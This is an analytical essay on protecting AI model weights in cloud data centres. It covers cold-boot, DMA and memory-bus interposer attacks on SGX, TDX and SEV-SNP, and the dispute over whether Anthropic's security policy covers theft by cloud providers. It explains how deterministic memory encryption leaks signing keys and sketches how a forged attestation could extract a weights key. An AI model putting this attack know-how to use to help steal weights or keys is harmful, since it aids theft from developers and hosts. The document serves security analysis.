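Memory encryption defeats the simplest physical attacks. In a cold-boot attack, an attacker chills a memory module so that its contents fade more slowly, moves it to another computer and reads it. On an ordinary server, this could give a technician whatever part of the weights was in that module. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the technician gets only ciphertext, because the key was in the processor and was lost when the power went off. Someone who steals the whole server or collects discarded modules also gets only ciphertext. Both designs also block a rogue plug-in card that tries to read protected memory directly.

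Encrypting memory gives real protection against a lone technician, who needs little skill to pull out a module but can't read the encrypted data on it. It also reduces the harm from mistakes in disposing of old hardware.

A recorder that stays on the memory bus is a different matter. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, sets out what its processors promise for SGX, an older technology that protects single programs, and for TDX:

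| What the attacker tries to do | Using software | Using physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Protected | Partly protected |
| Change the data | Protected | Not protected, or partly protected with the optional integrity codes |
| Put back old data | Protected | Not protected |

Intel calls the protection against reading partial, meaning that the encryption holds against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold-boot attack. The processor encrypts each 64-byte line as four 16-byte blocks. Because the encryption is deterministic, someone who watches for long enough can build a dictionary of these blocks. An attacker who knows or can guess what the data was once will recognise it the next time.

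Programmers can make this harder by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that doing so once only makes the dictionary longer. The program would have to use new random values every time it wrote to memory and would need extra space to store them.

### What AMD and Intel leave out

Researchers have since built interposers that attack both companies' designs, but neither company treated the results as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that such a device exposed encrypted data while the server was running, but announces no remedy because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". AMD had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to researchers who used another physical method.

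Intel (2025) responded to two earlier interposer attacks by saying that its encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. When the researchers behind one of the attacks extended it to newer memory, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that their work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

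Both companies can cite earlier documents for these exclusions. Intel cites its own 2021 paper, and AMD's 2020 white paper excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine on the grounds that they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. But the exclusions were less clear than the bulletins suggest. AMD's white paper excludes "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", and the matching line in its table of threats is about corrupting memory. A device that only reads data from the bus doesn't corrupt memory, so a customer reading the table could reasonably have thought that encryption would protect against it.

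Intel's older documents are even more confusing. Its white paper on TDX names two main adversaries, one of them a cloud provider's technician who tries to steal a customer's secrets by hooking into the memory bus. That is very close to the case that worries model developers. The white paper then says TDX defends against only a limited set of hardware attacks. But its table lists the extraction of readable data by hardware as something TDX mitigates, whereas the 2026 paper promises only partial protection.

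Asad and colleagues defend excluding physical attacks from the threat model on the grounds that the customer distrusts the provider as hypervisor operator but trusts it as physical host. They argue that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" this decision. They also point out that AMD has begun to address physical attacks. Its firmware now checks at start-up for one kind of memory manipulation, and the attestation report records whether the check finished.

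This is a fair description of what the chips do, but the customer still depends on the provider's guards, cameras and metal scans to keep a recorder off the memory bus. Intel now advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

The exclusion would matter less if such attacks were too expensive to be worthwhile. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make theft by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", rather than impossible. AMD named local access among the obstacles in 2020, but a provider already has it, so the viability of these attacks depends on how hard the equipment is to build and use.

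### How others describe the protection

Customers are more likely to read a cloud company's product page than a chip maker's threat model. Microsoft's *Key foundations for protecting your data with Azure confidential computing* advertises encryption that prevents unauthorised viewing of data "even with physical access in the datacenter". This claim holds against someone who pulls out a memory module, but Microsoft doesn't limit it to that case. The same announcement introduces servers that use Intel's SGX, which was the target of the two earlier interposer attacks that Intel declined to treat as vulnerabilities.

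Google's confidential computing service encrypts customers' data whenever it is in main memory, but the processor has to decrypt the data to compute on it. Google's statement that the data will stay "private and encrypted even while being processed" therefore can't be strictly correct. Engineers' documentation can also overstate the protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks", but that passage doesn't mention the physical attacks that Intel excludes.

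## The case that whoever can open the server can read it

Some engineers who accept everything AWS and AMD say about their designs still wouldn't trust a server that someone else can take apart. They agree that an administrator can't log in to a Nitro machine and that a stolen memory module holds only ciphertext. But they expect that a capable team with physical access to the server and plenty of time would find another way to read its data.

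### One open path is enough

A server has to decrypt the weights somewhere, so the customer has to block every path to the readable copy. These paths include the key that opens the weights file, the network card, the memory bus, the PCIe link, the accelerator's memory, the firmware, and the secrets that the chip uses to sign attestation reports. An attacker who holds the machine needs only one path that the designers overlooked or thought too expensive to block. If there are ten paths and each defence independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

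Those figures are only an illustration, and they leave out some of the attacker's advantages. A provider can buy a second server of the same model and practise on it, where the customer won't notice failed attempts. The designers had to choose their defences years earlier, before they knew what equipment the attacker would have.

The argument doesn't prove that every server is readable, though. Designers can reduce the number of paths by keeping the data encrypted everywhere except inside one chip, which would force the attacker to open the chip itself. Whether an attacker can read a particular server therefore depends on which paths remain open and what it costs to use them.

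### Memory that outlasts the power

Until 2008, most security experts assumed that DRAM lost its contents almost as soon as the power went off. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested this on six computers dating from 1999 to 2007. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge, which slowly leaks away, so the computer has to keep recharging the cell. When the recharging stops, the bit survives for a while. At normal operating temperatures, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average.

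Cooling the chips gave an attacker far more time. The researchers cooled them to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. Fewer than 1% of the bits had typically decayed after ten minutes without power. They also kept one module in liquid nitrogen for an hour and found errors in only 0.17% of its bits.

Their simplest attack was to restart the computer with a tiny program that copied whatever remained in memory. Cutting the power first gave the operating system no chance to wipe anything. If the computer was set to clear its memory at startup, they could move the cold memory modules to another computer and read them there.

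Halderman and colleagues then searched the copy for encryption keys. Disk encryption software keeps its key in memory along with other values calculated from it, which the researchers could use to correct errors in the key. Even with 10% of the bits wrong, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, within seconds. Their automated attack on BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, took about 25 minutes on a laptop with two gigabytes of memory. A thief could recover the key to a model's weights file in the same way.

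Cold-boot attacks are more awkward in a data centre than on a stolen laptop. *Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks* (Weis, 2014) points out that they interrupt the running system and don't reliably capture everything. It also describes a method that would suit a dishonest provider much better. The attacker installs memory modules that keep their contents without power, waits until the victim is using the server, and then removes them, without needing to cool them or work quickly.

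Halderman and colleagues knew of no simple remedy. Owners could glue the memory modules in place, or fit sensors that overwrite the memory when someone opens the case, but the sensors would need their own backup power and add to the cost. They thought that routinely encrypting memory would prevent the attack, as long as the key was erased when the machine lost power.

Chip makers later built this. In the basic version that AMD (2018) describes, the processor generates a key each time it starts and uses it to encrypt all of main memory. This defeats both the spray can and Weis's substitute modules. It doesn't stop an administrator, because the processor still decrypts the memory for the hypervisor. In its white paper, AMD also promised strong protection against "DRAM interface snooping", meaning listening on the wires, and suggested the technique for remote data centres with limited physical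 security. AMD promises less now that researchers have built interposers.

### Plug-in devices that read memory

Network cards and many other devices use direct memory access, which means they read and write main memory without going through the processor, because this is faster. For years, any device with this ability could reach all of memory, so an attacker could plug in a malicious device and copy whatever the computer was working on. Halderman and colleagues list earlier attacks of this kind through PCI slots and FireWire ports.

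Manufacturers responded with the IOMMU, a circuit that limits each device to the parts of memory that the operating system has assigned to it. *Thunderclap*, a 2019 paper by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, tested this protection with a device that behaved like a working network card. An operating system has to share some memory with a network card, and the researchers used that shared memory to reach data the card should not have been able to read. The device captured private network traffic before encryption and got past the IOMMU protections of macOS, FreeBSD and Linux. Windows used the IOMMU only in limited cases and remained vulnerable.

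The IOMMU can protect a cloud provider from a malicious card, but the provider's software normally controls it, so a provider that wants to read a customer's memory can change the settings. With confidential virtual machines, the hardware refuses a device access to protected memory even if the hypervisor has allowed it.

Neither of these older attacks works in its basic form against a properly configured confidential virtual machine, so a team with executive backing would probably use attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

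### Habryka's argument about Claude's weights

In November 2025 the general argument became an accusation against a particular company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by running its Claude models in other companies' data centres. The argument in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four premises:

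1. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of those companies could give a team virtually unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
4. Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, including teams at the companies that host them.

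Habryka infers the first premise from the long list of regions where the three companies offer Claude. This evidence is indirect, because a cloud company can accept requests in one region and process them in another. But a thief needs only one site, so the exact number hardly matters.

For the second premise, he suggests that the team could alter an access log, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared. He doubts that Anthropic has camera feeds or tamper-proof entry records for every machine that runs Claude. He seems right that, even if it did, it couldn't easily check whether the provider was telling the truth about where the machines were.

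Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He didn't think the company had been especially reckless, and he wrote that he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since weights that are easy to steal might discourage companies from racing to build more powerful models.

The replies treated three separate questions as one: whether anyone at a cloud company would attempt the theft, whether Anthropic's promise covers it, and whether the theft would succeed.

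### Would a cloud company try it?

Habryka guessed that there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of this work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. At a constant 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt over five years would be about 27%, though the rate could change a great deal as models become more valuable.

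Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, said in a Twitter exchange that Habryka copied into the thread that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. Hodak put the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

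Habryka answered by citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud for what he thought was a smaller gain. He also sketched a case in which stealing Claude's weights would be profitable for Microsoft. In this case, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best AI model, the theft makes Microsoft 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

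If Habryka's 10% means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft breaks even if exposure would cost the company 30% of its value. Volkswagen's shares fell by roughly a third in the first two trading days after its scandal broke. On Habryka's figures, a loss of that size would make the theft slightly unprofitable on average, but a slightly lower chance of getting caught would make it profitable. The calculation also leaves out the risk of prison, which executives would bear personally.

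No such attempt appears to have become public. This is very weak evidence against Habryka's view, because he thought an attempt was unlikely and a successful theft might go unnoticed.

His estimate seems defensible as a rough guess, but nobody has the data to support a precise figure. It also covers only theft that benefits the provider, so it leaves out theft by staff whom foreign intelligence services have recruited.

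### Does Anthropic's promise cover it?

The promise is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the RSP of Habryka's title, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic had set safeguards called ASL-3 for its more capable models, including any that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

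Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams and its "internal employees" among the attackers it would guard against, but a footnote limited which employees this covered. Anthropic promised to mitigate the "basic" risk from insiders without access to "systems that process model weights". It excluded from that promise the "sophisticated" risk from insiders who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Before that month, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

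Habryka and Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether a Google or Amazon executive counts as one of Anthropic's insiders. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. He wrote that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies, and that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered in a brief private message that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton's public comment didn't include a claim that the protections would stop a provider's executives.

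Karnofsky also said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and he linked to the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat. He added that, for models at this level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, and that theft by a cloud company wouldn't add much to that risk. Habryka replied that he had asked five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that none of them read "insider" that way. Another reader searched RAND's report on securing model weights and found that it almost always discusses insider threats in terms of employees.

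The wording mostly supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May change by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Anthropic also required itself to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria, which would be odd if the partner's staff were exempt. In Karnofsky's favour, the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on a person's access to systems and doesn't mention their employer.

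Another of the policy's exclusions might help Anthropic more. It covers about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Habryka argued that it doesn't cover the cloud companies, because the theft wouldn't require such flaws and because any list that included Amazon and Google would soon exceed ten. But the exclusion depends on a group's abilities, whether or not the theft uses them. Since 2014, Google has employed a team to find unknown flaws in other companies' software, so it fits the description better than Habryka allowed.

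Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people this involved. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation didn't matter, because theft is unauthorised by definition, and that the footnote refers to access to the machines. Another reader pointed out that criminals often hack an insider and use that person's access. If the exemption covers a large share of technical staff, Anthropic's promise to withstand organised criminals is therefore also harder to believe.

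Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. This narrower reading does not exempt most people in a provider's data centres. He said the attackers Anthropic had promised to guard against included, in his view, partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such strong protection unlikely, so they disagreed about whether the theft would work.

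Habryka had suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Anthropic kept essentially the same definition in its February 2026 risk report.

### Could the team get the weights out?

One commenter rejected the third premise, arguing that even someone standing in the data hall can't get around a well-built cloud's access controls. The commenter gave Nitro as an example, cited NCC Group's report, and accused Habryka of confusing physical proximity with access to the system.

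This is a good reason to doubt that an executive could walk up to a server and log in, but a poor reason to doubt that someone could read its memory by attaching equipment to the hardware, which NCC Group didn't examine. The commenter also described controls that "resist individual operators", whereas Habryka's attacker is a team acting with the company's authority. Such a team might not need to open the server, because people senior enough to control AWS's signing process could approve a hypervisor that copies memory, though they would need several engineers to help and keep quiet.

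Habryka replied that physical access has a long history of easy exploits. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could obtain the unencrypted weights, but he didn't demonstrate an attack or show which protections those racks use. His original post relied heavily on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper on confidential inference. He reasoned that Anthropic wouldn't have published the paper's recommendations if its providers already followed them. That is a reasonable inference about how common the protections are, but much weaker evidence that a team could defeat them once they are in place.

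Habryka is clearly right about a server that doesn't encrypt its memory, because a recorder on the memory bus can capture the weights as the model loads. If the server encrypts its memory, the team still needs a way to extract the weights or a key from the recorded ciphertext.

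## Whether memory encryption survives a listening device on the memory bus

A recorder on a protected server's memory bus captures only ciphertext, and nobody has found a practical way to break AES, the cipher that both AMD and Intel use. However, these processors apply AES in a way that lets a listener see when the same data repeats. This is of little use for most data, but it can be enough to recover a whole cryptographic key that is in use.

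The listener also misses much of what the processor does, because only data that the processor fetches from DRAM or writes back to it crosses the bus. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's chips don't encrypt the caches (small, fast memories inside the processor), because encrypting every access to them would be unacceptably slow. A listener on the bus can't reach the unencrypted data there.

### How the processor encrypts a block

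*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, gives AES-XTS and AES-XEX as the methods that current TEEs use. For whole blocks of memory they work in essentially the same way. The processor takes 16 bytes of data, P, and turns them into 16 bytes of ciphertext, C:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is AES encryption with a secret key. T, called the tweak, is a 16-byte number that the processor computes from a secret key and the block's physical address. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original value, so the processor can recover the data as P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D is AES decryption.

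Because of the tweak, T, a block of zeros at one address encrypts differently from a block of zeros at another. But T depends only on the key and the address, so the encryption doesn't vary with time. If a program writes the same data to the same address on Monday and again on Friday, and the machine hasn't restarted with a new key, the same ciphertext crosses the bus on both days. AES never turns two different inputs into the same output under one key, so a listener who sees two matching ciphertexts at one address under that key knows for certain that the data matches too.

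When two ciphertexts differ, the listener learns only that the data differ. Changing a single bit of the plaintext scrambles the whole ciphertext block, so the listener cannot tell a small change from a large one.

Suppose a bank's program stores its latest loan decision in one block of memory as either "approved" or "refused". The listener sees one ciphertext for Ann, another for Bob, and then Ann's ciphertext again for Carol. This reveals that Ann and Carol got the same answer. If the listener knows that Ann got her loan, they can work out the other two decisions and every later decision stored in that block.

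Engineers originally standardised AES-XTS for disks, where repeated ciphertext matters less. A thief who takes a disk usually sees each block once, but a recorder on the memory bus sees a block every time it crosses the bus. Software attacks on SEV-SNP, such as those in Wilke's 2025 doctoral thesis, exploited the same repetition without a recorder. Where the hardware stops software from reading the ciphertext, an attacker has to tap the bus to get it.

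### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Signing data digitally is a good example of a computation that leaks information. The common kind of signature uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. To sign, a program has to multiply a public point G by a secret 256-bit number k, which means adding G to itself k times. That is too many additions to do one at a time, so the program uses a table.

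The program first computes 0G, 1G, 2G, up to 15G, and stores these 16 points in memory. Then it splits k into groups of four bits, each a number from 0 to 15. For each group, from left to right, it multiplies its running total by 16 and adds the stored point for that group.

For example, if k = 695, its four-bit groups are 2, 11 and 7. The program looks up entry 2, which is 2G. It multiplies this by 16 to get 32G and adds entry 11 to get 43G. It then multiplies by 16 again to get 688G and adds entry 7 to get 695G. The sequence of entries it looked up (2, 11, 7) reveals the secret k.

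A listener on the memory bus can recover a secret without decrypting anything if a program uses that secret to choose entries from a 16-entry table. The program fills the table in a fixed order, so the listener can label the 16 ciphertexts from 0 to 15 as they cross the bus. Each later look-up sends one of those ciphertexts over the bus again, and its label reveals four bits of the secret. After 64 look-ups, the listener has all 256 bits.

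The recording can be incomplete. If the listener misses five of the 64 look-ups, about a million (16⁵) possibilities remain. A computer can test them all in moments by multiplying G by each one and comparing the result with the one the signature makes public.

Cryptographers have known for decades that table look-ups can reveal a key to someone who sees which addresses a program uses. Careful programmers therefore write constant-time code, which runs the same steps and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. For example, it might read all 16 entries of a table every time and copy the one it needs to a fixed location in memory. The addresses then reveal nothing about the secret, but that location still receives only 16 different values, so only 16 different ciphertexts ever appear there.

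The tweak at the fixed place differs from the tweaks in the table, so the listener may not know at first which ciphertext stands for which entry. There are about 21 trillion ways to match 16 ciphertexts to 16 entries, which a large group of computers could search. Watching the program handle even a few numbers that the listener already knows would greatly reduce the number of matchings to try. Guessing k without any of this information would mean searching about 10⁷⁷ numbers.

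In most elliptic-curve signatures k is a one-time number, and what the attacker wants is the signer's permanent private key, d. The two are tied together by the signature itself, which consists of two numbers, r and s:

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, n is a public constant, and "mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n, like hours on a clock. Anyone who has the message and the signature knows everything in this equation except k and d. A listener who learns k can therefore compute d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n), so a single signature can be enough to expose a key that was meant to last for years.

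### Three experiments

Lee, Jung and colleagues were the first to attack a protected processor by listening on its memory bus. They described the attack, Membuster, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) and presented it at a security conference a few months later, in 2020. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap in 2025 and extended it later that year as TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) described in a conference poster.

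| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Other access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | SGX on a desktop processor, DDR4 memory | About $170,000 to buy a commercial analyser | Modified driver for SGX on the host | Up to 96% of the words in a document |
| WireTap | SGX on a server processor, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Control of the host's software and a slowed memory bus | Attestation key |
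| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on server processors, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Modified kernel on the host | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and the kernel is the core of the host's operating system.

#### Membuster read addresses

Membuster differs somewhat from the other two attacks, though people often cite them together. Lee and colleagues attacked the desktop version of SGX, which had stronger encryption than today's servers use. According to *TEE Anchor*, its tweak changed with every write, so repeated data didn't produce repeated ciphertext. Lee and colleagues recorded memory addresses instead of data, because ordinary memory modules have to receive addresses unencrypted to find anything.

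Lee and colleagues mainly attacked Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice and Chrome. Hunspell stores its dictionary as many short lists and checks a word by searching the list where it belongs, so each word produces its own sequence of memory addresses. They ran Hunspell on their own copy of the same public dictionary, noted which sequence went with each word, and compared these with the recording from the protected machine.

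When Lee and colleagues used *The Wizard of Oz* as the secret document, the basic attack recovered at most 21% of the words, because frequent words such as "the" and "Oz" stayed in the cache and never crossed the bus. They then changed the driver so that the dictionary had to share a small part of the cache, and ran other programs that competed for the same part. This raised the figure to 85%, or 95% excluding very common words. The 96% in the table comes from a document of 10,000 words with no repeats, which suits the attack unusually well.

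These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the attack works. Lee and colleagues had limited time with the equipment and ran each version of the attack once. They also scored it by picking, from several high-ranking reconstructions, the one closest to the original document, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Even so, an attacker doesn't need to recover 95% of a confidential letter to learn what it is about.

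Membuster is much less worrying for model weights. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B reads its weights in the same order whatever their values, so the addresses reveal the model's size and layout but not the weights. Users' text is more exposed because the software looks up pieces of words in a table, much as a spell checker does.

The widely quoted $170,000 was the purchase price of one analyser in a survey of what vendors offered. Lee and colleagues did the experiment with a proprietary machine from SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer that took part in the work. They found other analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a thief in 2020 who wanted the equipment for a few weeks would have paid far less than $170,000.

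#### WireTap read data

By the time of WireTap, Intel had moved SGX to servers and changed its encryption. The desktop version protected at most 512 megabytes, and the 16-gigabyte example model would need more than thirty times that. Chuang and colleagues describe the change in encryption as a tradeoff for raising the limit to a terabyte. Intel gave up the changing tweak, so ciphertext began to repeat.

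The WireTap group put a passive interposer between the processor and a memory module in a server with a third-generation Xeon processor, and recorded the data. Old recording equipment can't keep up with a modern memory bus, so they slowed the bus down. Keysight (2025), a test instrument maker, gives the reduced speed as 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half the normal speed for such servers. The researchers also kept emptying the processor's cache so that the data they wanted would cross the bus. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they obtained the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

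Before WireTap, cryptographers knew what deterministic encryption reveals, but companies that relied on SGX could argue that exploiting it on a real server would take a well-funded laboratory. WireTap showed that it could be done with second-hand equipment that cost less than a good laptop.

#### TEE.fail and the newer servers

TEE.fail showed that the attack also works on DDR5, despite its higher speed, and on systems other than SGX, the only one WireTap had attacked. Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic on servers with fifth-generation Xeon processors and on AMD servers with Zen 5, then AMD's latest design. They used old analysers that were not designed for the purpose, and they write that a computer hobbyist could afford the whole set-up.

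The recorder could capture traffic on only one of the machine's 16 DDR5 memory channels. Intel's processors need at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, before they will turn on SGX or TDX. If the attacker had not influenced which channel the data used, most of the useful traffic would have gone through the other 15.

The host's kernel assigns physical memory to each protected program, so Chuang and colleagues worked out which addresses belonged to which memory module and modified the kernel to put the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. The kernel could also push data out of the cache and stop the protected program at chosen moments, which let them match their recording of the bus to the steps of the computation.

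Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) also points out that TEE.fail requires a compromised kernel. This requirement seriously hinders a burglar or a technician working alone, but not a provider, which installs the kernel, or a technician working with one of the provider's administrators.

SGX and TDX are supposed to withstand a hostile kernel, so the only part of TEE.fail outside the chip makers' threat models is the device on the bus. Both companies gave this as their reason for not treating the attack as a flaw to fix.

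On the Intel servers, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key at the root of the machine's attestation by observing a single signing operation. The server was fully patched, and Intel's own service rated it as up to date. On the AMD server, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was constant-time, and AMD's ciphertext hiding was available on that processor, but neither protected the keys from a device recording traffic on the memory bus.

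The price of under $1,000 covers the equipment but not the researchers' time. It takes skill to work out how Intel spreads addresses across memory modules and to find the right few moments in a long recording. But a company that builds its own servers employs people with that skill, and they can now start from published work.

### Why the weights themselves stay hidden

None of these experiments produced a copy of a model's weights, because the method suits a different kind of data. Intel describes it as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", which means data with few likely values. The table in the signature example had 16 possible entries, while model weights have a far larger range of likely values.

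A 16-byte block holds eight weights of 16 bits each, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Real weights cluster around zero, so these are not all equally likely. But even if each weight had only a thousand plausible values, the block would still have 1,000⁸ = 10²⁴ plausible contents.

The attacker can't compute the dictionary on another computer without the encryption key, so the protected machine itself has to write each known value to the target address while the recorder is running. At a billion writes a second, 10²⁴ entries would take about 32 million years. The dictionary would work for only that address, because each address has a different tweak, and the example model fills a billion blocks.

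An attacker listening on the memory bus gains little from seeing a model's weights repeatedly. The weights don't change while the model is in service, so each block produces the same ciphertext every time, and the attacker learns only that the block hasn't changed. Blocks that contain only zeros might be recognisable, but a list of them would be of little use.

A key that is only stored in memory is protected for the same reason. The 32-byte key to a weights file fills two blocks with random bits, which no dictionary will contain. A key becomes vulnerable when a program processes it a few bits at a time and, at each step, writes one of a few possible values to memory. Public-key operations such as signing often work like this. Decrypting a file with AES usually doesn't, because modern processors have instructions that do this inside the chip.

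A listener on the memory bus probably could not learn the weights key by observing the file's decryption. The weak spot is the step before, when the developer sends that key to the server.

### What a thief can do with a stolen key

On an Intel server, a small protected program signs the attestation reports. A second program holds a key that Intel has certified and uses it to certify the first program's signing key. TEE.fail recovered the second program's key. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own signing key and then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a machine with no protection.

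A provider that wanted a developer's weights could use such a key to sign a false report, without listening to the server that runs the model. It would start its own software on an ordinary machine and write the report to include the fingerprint the developer expects and a public key whose private half the provider holds. The developer's key service would find a valid signature and the right fingerprint, encrypt the weights key with that public key, and send it. The provider could then decrypt the weights file, which it already stores.

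Unless the developer accepts reports only from particular chips, the stolen key can come from any genuine, fully updated Intel server. The provider can buy one and take it apart in a workshop, where there are no cameras or metal detectors to get past and no customers who might notice a slowdown. If the developer does restrict the chips, the team has to get at one of the permitted servers.

AMD's attestation keys look harder to steal by listening on the memory bus. On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor signs the attestation reports. TEE.fail recovered keys from software in a customer's virtual machine on these chips, but it doesn't report taking AMD's own attestation key from the bus. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers stole the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from its first SEV-SNP chips, called Milan, without recording bus traffic. They exploited a flaw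 in how the Secure Processor decrypts firmware to run their own code on it, then read out the secret through a badly guarded circuit.

Even where attestation is sound, someone listening on the memory bus can target the customer's own keys. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential programs inside SGX. All the network's machines share one master key. The researchers could have forged an attestation report to join the network, but they instead recovered one machine's private key directly from the bus and used it to get the master key. They did this to show that protecting Intel's signing programs wouldn't be enough.

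A listening device on the memory bus might expose model weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights key is encrypted with the loader's public key and sent over the provider's network, so the provider can record the message. If the loader's software then uses its private key in small pieces that reach the memory bus, the device could capture that key, and the provider could decrypt the message. The loader uses each private key only briefly, so the provider might get a single chance per start. But it can restart the server as often as it likes, and if every server loads the same encrypted file, it has to succeed only once.

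This second route depends on details that the published experiments don't cover, such as which cryptographic library the loader uses and whether its working data stays in the cache. The route would plausibly work against a loader whose developers hadn't thought about ciphertext, but it is hard to say whether it would work if they had.

### Newer processors and work from 2026

Chuang and colleagues expect listening to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has told them that no update can change the encryption circuit in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* likewise concludes that waiting for better hardware wasn't realistic as of 2026. Intel says the method extends to platforms including its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6. A customer who buys a protected Intel server today should therefore assume that a listener can build a dictionary.

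Memory keeps getting faster. AMD (2026) says that its Zen 6-based EPYC 9006 processors can use DDR5 modules at up to 12,800 million transfers per second, nearly ten times the speed at which WireTap captured memory traffic. The second-hand analysers used in these experiments would be useless at full speed.

Memory speed is a weak defence against a provider, however, because the provider can usually lower it. The provider also controls the machine's start-up settings and can record on a server with no customers. A customer could try to detect the slowdown by timing memory from inside the virtual machine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), whose *DDRop* attack alters memory traffic, agree that slowing the bus made the earlier DDR5 devices easier to notice, and say those devices were also bulky. Their own small board works at full speed, but it drops data and doesn't record any. Hiding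 a recorder in a live production server is therefore still harder than recording on a workshop bench, and anyone who assumes the provider will listen to the customer's own machine may be defending the wrong machine.

### What would settle the point

For the Intel and AMD servers that Chuang and colleagues tested, it is fairly clear that memory encryption hides bulk data from a listening device but doesn't reliably hide keys in use. People who think that memory encryption and attestation suffice can still hope that a later chip will protect those keys, or that customers can protect them by taking more precautions than the victims in these experiments did.

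To test whether a later chip is vulnerable to TEE.fail's method, researchers would have a protected machine write the same data to the same address several times and compare the ciphertexts that cross the bus. If the ciphertexts match, a listener can build a dictionary of them, and a faster bus only makes the equipment more expensive. If they differ every time, the method fails, although a listener could still read the addresses. AMD and Intel could state in the documentation for each new processor whether repeated writes produce the same ciphertext, and researchers could then check it.

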